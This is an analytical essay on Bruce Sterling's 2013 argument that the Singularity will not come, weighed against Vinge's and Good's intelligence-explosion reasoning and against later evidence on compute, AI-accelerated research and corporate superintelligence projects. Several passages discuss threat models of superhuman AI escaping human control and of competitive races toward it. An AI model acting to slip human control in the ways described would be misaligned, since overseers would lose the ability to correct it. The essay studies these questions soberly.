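# Bruce Sterling's Edge essay "The Singularity: There's No There There"

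## The essay and the idea it rejects

"The Singularity: There's No There There" is an essay by the American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, which Edge (2013) published online in January 2013. It is about the Singularity, a predicted moment when intelligence greater than human takes over technological progress and existing ideas about the future stop working. Sterling argues that this moment is not coming and that people can stop fearing it. The essay has four paragraphs and fewer than 250 words, many of which respond to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who made the term "Singularity" famous.

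Sterling, born in Texas in 1954, helped found cyberpunk, the 1980s movement that turned science fiction towards computer networks and street life, and edited its best-known anthology, *Mirrorshades* (1986). He has also written nonfiction about hackers and design. His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) follows humanity as it splits into altered subspecies, so he already knew the idea he was dismissing.

### The Edge question

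John Brockman founded the website Edge.org in 1996, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02013* (2013). Each year he asked scientists, writers and artists one broad question and published their short answers. George Dyson, a historian of technology, suggested the question for 2013, "What *should* we be worried about?", and Bio-IT World's *Worries for 2013* (2013) reported more than 150 contributors. The series ended after twenty years, when Brockman's *The Edge Question—2018* (2018) asked contributors for their last question.

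Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013) invited contributors to raise a worry that the public had not yet noticed or to name "something that you have stopped worrying about, even if others do". Sterling chose the second option. Motherboard's *What 150 of the World's Smartest Scientists Are Worried About* summarized his answer as "Don't worry—there won't be a singularity." Vinge, listed next to him, wrote about nuclear war. By 22 January, Edge's *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013) was quoting a journalist who thought Sterling was "itching to start a giant fight among futurists".

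### What Vinge had forecast

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to intelligence greater than human:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with their users.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
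- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

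Vinge thought minds better than human ones would change everything because they would invent things faster, including still better minds, each arriving sooner than the last. He compared the step to an earlier one in evolution. Natural selection has to try out each solution in the world, over generations, while people can run through the possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those mental trials at much higher speed would leave humans about as far behind as humans left the other animals. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

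Vinge credited the idea of this loop to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not followed his argument to its disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

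Vinge also distinguished his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that kept speeding up, whereas Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence. Without it, he added in parentheses, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling later based his last paragraph on that remark.

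Sterling opens his essay by noting that twenty years have passed since Vinge wrote about the Singularity. This weakens Vinge's forecast less than it might seem to, because only about eight years of its window, 2005 to 2030, had gone by in January 2013. Sterling calls the Singularity an "aging sci-fi notion" that "has lost its conceptual teeth", which is a judgement about the idea's reputation as much as about its truth. He does not claim that the forecast had failed.

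### Kurzweil's new job

Sterling's first piece of evidence was Ray Kurzweil's move to Google, announced a month earlier. Kurzweil, an American inventor whose machines include the first to read print aloud to blind people, was the Singularity's best-known promoter. *Fast Company*, in *Ray Kurzweil now on the job at Google* (2012), called him its "foremost" evangelist, and Sterling calls him its "chief evangelist". On 14 December 2012 Kurzweil announced that he was joining Google as a director of engineering. According to AFP's *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), he told readers of his newsletter that he had predicted self-driving cars and question-answering phones in 1999. Critics had called this unrealistic, he said, but Google now had both. At Google he hoped to help make the next decade's "unrealistic" visions real.

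Sterling treats the appointment as a comedown, because the visionary has taken "a straight engineering job" with "a firmly commercial enterprise". He argues that the company, despite its "weird fondness for AR goggles and self-driving cars", will not fund a cataclysm that ends the human era.

Kurzweil's appointment at Google is weak evidence for that. By his account, which insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014) relayed from *The Guardian*, he had been talking about artificial intelligence with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who told him to do the work at Google, with "Google-scale resources". His task was to help bring natural language understanding to the company. Google saw a reason to pay for machines that understand language, though it plainly had no wish to end the human era. Whether such research leads to superhuman AI (a machine that outperforms the best humans at essentially all intellectual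 work) does not depend on what Google's owners intended when they funded it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first two paragraphs of the essay hold the anniversary and the news about Kurzweil. The argument proper is in the other two, and it comes down to four claims:

1. **The signs are absent.** Sterling offers three observations. Computer hardware is not accelerating out of control. Machines are no closer to being "self-aware" than they were in the 1960s. And the wireless devices and cloud services of 2013 are a different kind of technology from the artificial minds that people imagined in the 1990s.
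2. **Nobody with power or money has a reason to cause a Singularity.** It "has no business model", no "major power group" wants to provoke one, and "nobody who matters" sees a reason to create one.
3. **What people get instead is an unabsorbed glut,** meaning an abundance of technology that society never properly takes in.
4. **So there is nothing to fear.** The Singularity is "no more to be fretted about than a landing of Martian tripods", the invaders of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

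The last of these is the conclusion, and it depends mostly on the claim about motives. The absence of signs in 2013 can show that a Singularity was not under way then, but it cannot show much about 2029 unless there is also some reason to think that nobody will produce those signs in the meantime. The only such reason Sterling gives is the lack of a business model. He never argues that superhuman AI is impossible. He could have, since Vinge himself had cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected critics of the idea that machines could think.

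The third claim is not cheerful either, since Sterling does not expect institutions to take in the new technology smoothly. He calls the glut a "junkyard" with "all kinds of mayhem" in it, and his only reassurance is that "the AI Rapture isn't lurking in there". (The Rapture, in some Protestant teaching, is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven.) A reader could accept the whole essay and still worry a good deal about technology.

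The title borrows from Gertrude Stein, who wrote of her childhood home in Oakland that there was no there there. Sterling persuades partly through religious vocabulary. He calls Kurzweil an "evangelist" and the cataclysm "eschatological", a term for doctrines about the end of the world, and he reassures readers with "Be not afraid", John Paul II's message at the start of his papacy in 1978. This language places the Singularity among religious beliefs, where missed dates are a familiar embarrassment. The mockery is good, but it doesn't refute Vinge's argument about a feedback loop.

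### Vinge's words, turned against him

Sterling wrote much of the essay in Vinge's own phrases, sometimes in quotation marks and sometimes not.

| Vinge in 1993 | Sterling in Edge, 2013 |
|---|---|
| "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" | "exponential runway beyond all hope of control" |
| "the arrival of self-aware machines" | "no closer to 'self-aware' machines" |
| "minds can exist on nonbiological substrates" | "minds on nonbiological substrates" |
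| "the power of the human brain" | "computational power of a human brain" |
| "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" | "a glut of technical riches never properly absorbed" |

The essay also has fainter echoes of Vinge. It uses "symptoms", his word for the signs by which people could tell whether a Singularity was coming. Its cataclysm that "abruptly ends the human era" recalls the abstract to the symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where Vinge (1993) wrote that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended".

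Sterling changes the meaning of two of the phrases he borrows from Vinge. In Vinge's essay, the "exponential runaway" happens after greater-than-human minds exist and start to improve themselves. He describes hardware before that point as following an "amazingly steady curve". Sterling applies "exponential runaway" (written as "runway", which may be a slip or a joke) to computer hardware in 2013 and reports that he sees nothing of the kind. Vinge would not have expected a runaway then, because his forecast required a steady curve at that stage, and a runaway without superhuman intelligence behind it would have contradicted his account of the cause.

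The second is the phrase about substrates, which comes from Vinge's report of an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. The participants generally agreed that a mind does not have to be made of living tissue. Sterling replies that phones and cloud services are "an entirely different cyber-paradigm". His claim is about what the industry was selling in 2013, so it doesn't contradict the workshop's claim about what is possible in principle.

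Sterling's most effective borrowing from Vinge is the glut, which he uses in Vinge's sense. Vinge mentioned it in passing as what people would have if superhuman intelligence never came, and he described such a future at greater length and more favorably elsewhere in his own essay. Sterling chooses the less flattering version and says it describes the present.

### The first version, from 2004

Sterling had been making this case for almost nine years. On 11 June 2004 he gave a talk in San Francisco, *The Singularity* (Sterling, 2004), for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. Its full title was "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", and the recording, *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, lasts an hour and 16 minutes. Three days later the foundation's co-founder posted a summary, *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004), that mixes quotation with paraphrase, so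 not every line in it is Sterling's wording.

In 2004 Sterling said that the Singularity was already "showing its age", "like most end-of-history notions". It was almost 2005, and the world was still intelligible. This was consistent with Vinge's prediction, since he had said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005. Sterling also quoted the remark about the glut and said that it sounded like "a great description of the current historical epoch". In Brand's paraphrase, he added that the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble of the 1990s and had no business model. The line about the business model was then a jibe at a fashion, but by 2013 Sterling had made it into a claim about what companies and governments would fund.

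Other parts of the talk went deeper than the essay. Sterling complained that believers in the Singularity never define "this magic term 'intelligence'". If you leave your terms undefined, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". The feedback loop works only if a machine can have more intelligence, and if having more reliably leads to more still. If nobody can say what the quantity is, the explosion may be a product of the wording. This objection has some force against Vinge, who admitted that it was hard to say what "strong superhumanity", a mind better than a human one and not merely faster, would be like. It has less force against Good, who defined his machine by what it could do and so needed no theory of intelligence. But Good still had to assume that each better designer could make the next improvement.

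Sterling then looked for earlier events that resembled a Singularity and found three. The atomic bomb was sudden and changed the world, then "blended in with other tools and problems", in Brand's words. LSD feels world-changing to those who take it, but by 2004 it had mostly disappeared. Computer viruses multiply exponentially on the network, and the network is still there. The comparisons are a fair warning about how people talk about new technologies. They are weak evidence about Vinge's forecast, because none of the three could design its own successor, and even the viruses of that period copied themselves without becoming more capable.

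Sterling was also more worried in the talk than in the essay. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. He sorted reactions to the Singularity into five groups, from people who neither know nor care to a "resistance" that wanted to give up certain technologies, and Brand counted him as a fellow traveller of the resistance. Sterling also discussed ways to slow a runaway technology. One was to let commerce strip science of its prestige and turn researchers into hired hands, though according to the summary this would still be dangerous. In the essay nine years later, he cited Ray Kurzweil's job at Google as a reason not to worry.

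The 2013 essay keeps the business model, the glut and the jokes about the Rapture from 2004. It drops the bomb, LSD, the viruses, the worry about industrialized cognition and the complaint that intelligence is undefined. Dropping that last complaint makes the argument easier to test. In 2004 the Singularity might have been a muddle, which no event could confirm, whereas the 2013 essay treats it as a forecast whose symptoms and backers can be looked for, so later events can count against Sterling as well as for him. Edge had asked contributors for worries they had given up, but Sterling does not say whether industrialized cognition was one of his.

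## Whether the signs of a Singularity were absent

Sterling's remark that "all the symptoms are absent" counts against Vinge only if Vinge's forecast required those symptoms by January 2013. Vinge had listed what people should expect to see if a Singularity was coming and if it was not. Sterling's three observations only partly overlap with those lists.

### What Vinge told people to look for

In 1993, under the heading "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?", Vinge tried to picture a future in which the Singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would own very powerful machines but be unable to improve them further, and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

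Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, gave a longer list and blamed software. Large projects meant to exploit new hardware would fail in increasingly spectacular ways, until customers lost interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly. Manufacturers would then slow down, and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would fail even without a physical barrier to progress. The world would be left with superb audiovisual entertainment and some very large databases, but without the software to exploit them. He called this the "Age of Failed Dreams". Someone in January 2013 could have recognised much of this in streaming video and the fashion for "big data". Sterling could have made a better case from this list than from the signs he chose.

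Timing depends on hardware parity, the point at which a computer's raw processing power equals that of a human brain. The participants in the 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines disagreed about how far off it was:

- A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand.
- Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, which means some time between 2002 and 2032.
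- Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. In that case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short (a factor of ten billion), and Vinge conceded that there might never be a Singularity.

Vinge also thought that writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than the brain. On the majority's estimate, January 2013 was about a third of the way through the range of dates for hardware just to match the brain. Vinge's forecast implied that there would be no self-aware machines by then, so their absence does not show whether he or Sterling was right.

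Vinge also gave two signs of an approaching Singularity that Sterling does not check. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until predictions of mass technological unemployment finally came true. Ideas would also spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. By 2013 social media had sped up the spread of ideas, but the telegraph and television had done the same earlier, and computers had not yet displaced many lawyers or programmers.

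Sterling could have used a weakness in Vinge's account, which allows the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who cause it. If a Singularity can arrive with almost no warning, years without signs of one are very weak evidence against the forecast, and nobody could have refuted it before 2030.

### Hardware

Sterling wrote that computer hardware was not accelerating out of control, and by 2013 one familiar measure, the clock speed of processors, had levelled off. Manufacturers had raised it for decades, until chips began to run too hot in about 2004, at between three and four billion cycles a second. They kept fitting more transistors onto each chip but used them to build several processors side by side. Clock speed levelled off in the early 2000s, when Vinge had said hardware performance would do so in a future without a Singularity, but the cause was heat, not a failure to automate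 design. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge also expected that if hardware and software stopped driving each other forward, simple, large structures such as memory would keep improving while other kinds of hardware stalled.

Graphics chips, which repeat one simple unit many times, were among the kinds that kept improving. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics chips sold to video game players to train a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights). Training took five to six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In that year's ImageNet contest, their program's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Networks of this general design dated from the 1980s, and the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power. They presented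 the work in December 2012, a month before Sterling's essay appeared. Sterling described the hardware correctly but, like nearly everyone outside the field, missed what people had just begun to do with it.

Computing power for AI has since grown very quickly. Emberson, of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Useful capacity can grow faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity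 grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

One data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the site can perform about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The fastest computers of the early 1990s performed about 10<sup>11</sup>. The increase is nearly ten orders of magnitude, which was the largest shortfall from hardware parity that anyone suggested at the 1992 workshop. The comparison is rough, because AI chips do arithmetic at much lower precision than the old supercomputers did, but lack of raw power is no longer a good reason to expect that Vinge was wrong.

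None of this growth is beyond control. A quantity that multiplies by 2.5 every year grows exponentially, but at a steady rate. In a runaway, the rate itself would rise because the products of growth would themselves produce more. Doubling might take nine months, then five, then two. The growth in new capacity has slowed since 2023, and people still decide on each chip order and each building. Sterling's sentence about hardware therefore remains true in December 2026, though Vinge expected only a steady curve at this stage.

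### "Self-aware" machines

Sterling's claim that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s is harder to check, because "self-aware" can mean several things. It can mean that the machine has subjective experience, which nobody knows how to test. It can mean that the machine has information about its internal states and can report it. Or it can mean only that the machine represents itself as one object among others, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it marks its position on a map. Vinge used "awake" and "self-aware" without choosing among these meanings.

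Researchers can at least test the second meaning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity inside a Claude model for a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Because Lindsey had added the pattern himself, a correct report could not simply be an imitation of how people talk about their minds. He called the ability highly unreliable and drew no conclusion about consciousness.

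Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reported a negative result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 openly available models questions about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned. If a model had private access to its own workings, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, but they did not. The two studies used different models and tasks, and together they suggest a narrow ability to introspect that appears only in some conditions. That is still more than anyone could have found in 1960s chat programs such as ELIZA, which rearranged a user's words according to a script.

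The larger problem for Sterling is that a Singularity doesn't require self-awareness in any of these senses. A system with no inner life would still set off Good's feedback loop if it designed better machines than people can.

### Phones and the cloud

Sterling's third sign was that wireless devices and the cloud belonged to a different paradigm from artificial minds, but much of that paradigm was already in Vinge's 1993 essay. Its recommended research projects included mobile interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, software for working in groups, and the internet as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was probably an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Vinge (2010) wrote in notes for a talk to AI researchers that "humans plus the cloud" was already evidence of radical change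 in human intellectual culture, and he kept his dates of 2005 to 2030 for the Singularity. By his account, the smartphone was a small step towards it.

Phones and cloud services did not make anyone superhumanly intelligent, so Sterling had some reason to be unimpressed. But the contrast between the cloud and artificial minds did not last. The leading AI models run in the same kind of data centres that serve phones, often owned by the same companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

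### Whether a self-feeding run has begun

Vinge's central sign of a Singularity was machines speeding up the creation of better machines. There was no evidence of this for Sterling to address in 2013, but there is a good deal now.

The clearest evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had worked on since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is little evidence of the loop, though, because a proof about prime numbers does not make the next model better.

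Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argued that the same thing will happen in AI research. Earlier in the year Patel, a technology podcast host, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away; he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. One reason is the speed of progress in domains where answers are easy to verify. In mathematics, developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts because a proof checker can test each one quickly. AI research is partly like this, since a test score can show whether a change helped, but a serious experiment may occupy expensive chips for weeks, and part of the skill is knowing which experiment to run.

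METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

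The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

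The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the causes of a doubling multiply together, a cause responsible for 80% of it contributes 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 was under 4%. They all now think it likely that in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will come to prefer having only AI researchers to having only the best human ones. Their calculations give dates for this from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods extend the same recent trends and the group's main model relies directly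 on METR's number.

AI can also speed up its own progress without causing an explosion. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, the gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the loop dies out after doubling the original gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 and the total gain at no more than 1.25 times the original. He argued that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources, and wrote that the data showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR published its estimate less than six weeks later. That estimate weakens his case but doesn't settle the question, because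 a loop that is about to die out can still double the pace for a while.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), Erdil doubted that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, would bring about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the same chance above 50%. This disagreement is much narrower than the one between Vinge and Sterling. Sterling compared the danger to a Martian landing, and most people would put the chance of that below 20%.

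### The unabsorbed glut

Sterling uses the glut to describe his own time, as he had in 2004. If he also meant it as evidence that no Singularity is coming, the inference is invalid. Vinge's remark has the form "if there is no superhuman intelligence, there will be a glut". A glut does not prove that there will be no superhuman intelligence, just as wet streets do not prove that it has rained when a street cleaner may have passed.

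A glut would be evidence for Sterling's view, though not proof, if it were more likely in a world with no Singularity ahead than in a world on the way to one. Vinge gave a reason to doubt that it is. He quoted "Edelson's Law", according to which the number of important insights that people fail to make grows exponentially with time, and he blamed this on technology advancing too fast for human minds to keep up. He thought people might begin to catch up if progress slowed. On this view, the glut gets worse as a Singularity approaches.

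Sterling's image of a junkyard partly fits two recent examples of poor absorption. The first is in computer security, where developers often publish the fix for a flaw before users receive it. An attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw, which used to take considerable time and expertise. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, did this without human help for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. AI has sped up the attack, but users still wait for their updates. The second example is in scientific publishing. In late 2025 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. It cited a flood of papers, which AI had made fast and easy to write.

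Other evidence points away from the glut Vinge described in 2007, in which demand for hardware falls because nobody can use it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. People evidently want the technology, though heavy use does not prove they use it well.

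The most developed modern argument close to Sterling's is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of organisations changing to suit those products. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous to adopt AI more slowly still. Sterling describes a glut without explaining how it arises, and the paper offers a mechanism for it. They are also more hopeful than Sterling, because they expect society to absorb the technology eventually, whereas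 he says it never does.

AI research, however, meets few of those obstacles. A laboratory that builds a better coding model can use it the same day, without waiting for a regulator or for customers to reorganise. If the loop runs mainly inside such companies, AI could become superhuman there while hospitals and factories went on adapting at the old pace. METR's estimate is evidence that the laboratories have begun to adopt their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the estimate mostly measures tasks with clear answers, and that a model trained on such tasks may still need slow experience in the world to learn much of what hospitals and factories require.

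## Whether anyone has a reason to build superhuman AI

Sterling's second premise is that nobody with money or power has a reason to bring about a Singularity. This premise has more substance than his joke about business models suggests. A company makes money by selling things to customers, and its shareholders can enjoy the profits only while courts enforce property rights and shops have something to sell. An event that ended the human era would end all of this. An army wants weapons that obey orders, and a government wants to go on governing. Vinge's own account strengthens the case, because he held that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be anybody's tool. If he was right, its builders could not control it, and a sensible investor would not spend billions of dollars to build it.

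Sterling's premise holds only if everyone involved shares Vinge's expectation and recognises the Singularity beforehand as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superhuman AI will stay docile, as Good hoped, has a strong motive to build it, even if that belief is badly mistaken, because such a machine could do almost any intellectual work that people now pay for.

### From artificial intelligence to Siri

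Sterling thought companies would instead sell separate pieces of AI. In 2015 he told Next Nature Network, a Dutch group that studies how technology and nature mix, that the field has always worked this way. Someone has a "far-fetched" metaphysical idea, such as a thinking machine, an academic tries to build it in a laboratory, and some part of the result turns out to be worth selling. The idea gets "unbundled" into computer vision, speech and robot grippers. Each is a big industry, but the pieces "do not fit together to form one super thing". Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not grip objects, and the machines that could did not talk. Sterling also doubted that the "real captains of the industry" believed in the original grand idea.

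Sterling also thought that trying to make machines more like people made them worse products. He compared it to insisting that a cargo aircraft lay eggs because it flies. Siri held hundreds of thousands of conversations at once, and Apple's customers wanted it to be more like Apple. He saw no reason to make it more like Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed testing whether machines could pass for human in conversation.

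Sterling called Siri an "actress machine" in *Thinking Machines*, his answer to that year's Edge question about machines that think. He said its scripted performance helped Apple sell music, films and apps, much as Minnie Mouse had worked for Disney. He complained that asking about Siri's feelings or civil rights distracted people from what its owners and engineers wanted to accomplish.

Unbundling was a fair description of the industry in 2015. But the comparison with aircraft weakens Sterling's argument. Engineers who stopped imitating birds built machines that fly faster and carry more than any bird. If computing is to thinking as an aircraft is to a bird, machines may one day outperform people at intellectual work without thinking at all, which is all that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires. Sterling also assumes that the pieces will stay separate, which was reasonable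 when each needed its own program and specialists.

### The replies of January 2013

The journalist George Dvorsky quoted two other critics in his reply of 19 January 2013, which Edge picked up. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist writing for *The New Yorker*, thought Sterling's optimism had "little to do with reality". Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* was "genuinely stonkered". He argued that if true AI never came, it would be because it was technically out of reach, not because nobody was interested or could see how to make money from it. Drum did not know whether AI would lead to a Singularity, but if it did, that would be "a natural evolution of AI" and would need no business model of its own.

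Dvorsky listed people who already had reasons to build better AI:

- **Search companies.** A leading AI researcher had estimated that moving from keyword search to real question answering was worth roughly a trillion dollars.
- **Makers of assistants and robots.** Dvorsky thought Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Siri.
- **Financial traders,** whose computers were already buying and selling within milliseconds.
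- **The US military,** which would not let other countries get a head start, especially since AI could help to develop other weapons.
- **Scientists** who wanted to understand the mind, and who might succeed first with neither a commercial nor a military purpose.

Dvorsky also thought Sterling was wrong about how a Singularity would come about. He expected it to come from specialised, efficient systems that would eventually operate beyond human understanding and control, not from a project to build a self-aware copy of the human brain.

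Sterling could have accepted nearly everything on the list. Search, assistants and automated trading are the kind of products he described two years later, and a bank that wants faster trades does not necessarily want a machine that designs its own successor. Dvorsky showed that better AI is profitable, but he gave little argument for his claim that investing in it would lead to something nobody could control.

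### Vinge's answer from 1993

Vinge had made that argument in the essay from which Sterling borrowed his phrases. He wrote that if a Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a ban only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. He also argued that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

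He had also noticed that people could work towards a Singularity without knowing it, since most developers who were extending human intelligence with computers did not recognise that they were doing so. Interfaces that freed people from their desks were already attracting a lot of effort because the economic advantages were obvious. Sterling later cited the phones that came from this work as evidence against him.

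The dispute is therefore about whether the Singularity could happen without anyone wanting it. If each step towards it is profitable for whoever takes that step, ordinary commercial decisions can add up to an outcome that none of the decision-makers would have chosen.

Suppose a new model would earn a company $1 billion, but releasing it creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company, which is worth $500 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the company should hold back. Now suppose a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model, and a second release would add no further risk. Holding back now costs the company $1 billion and no longer protects it. The rival reasons the same way and releases its model too. Both companies therefore have a business reason to risk a catastrophe that neither wants.

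Vinge's "it will" is still too strong. If the two companies could make a binding agreement, each would give up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. Governments have sometimes made such agreements. The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans them entirely, and most countries seem to have complied, although the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme.

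His argument also requires the steps toward superhuman AI to be profitable. There may be a stretch where every improvement costs tens of billions of dollars and earns almost nothing until superhuman AI is reached. Only someone who wanted superhuman AI itself would fund that stretch, so Sterling's question about the business model would matter a great deal there.

### What companies and governments did next

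In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million. DeepMind had little to sell, and its declared aim was to "solve intelligence". All three founders contributed, as did Sterling, to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), which lists Hassabis as a vice-president of engineering at Google DeepMind and Suleyman as its head of applied AI. So by the time Sterling doubted that captains of industry believed in the grand idea, Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a laboratory whose founders believed in it. Google may have wanted only the useful by-products, and Suleyman's job title suggests that it wanted at least those, but its money funded the research in either case.

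Several companies have since named superintelligence as their goal. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim for it. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Suleyman in November. The hardest case for Sterling's argument is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet result, co-founded in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Although the company did not plan to sell anything until it had reached that goal, investors put in $1 billion within three months, funding the development period that Sterling thought had no business model.

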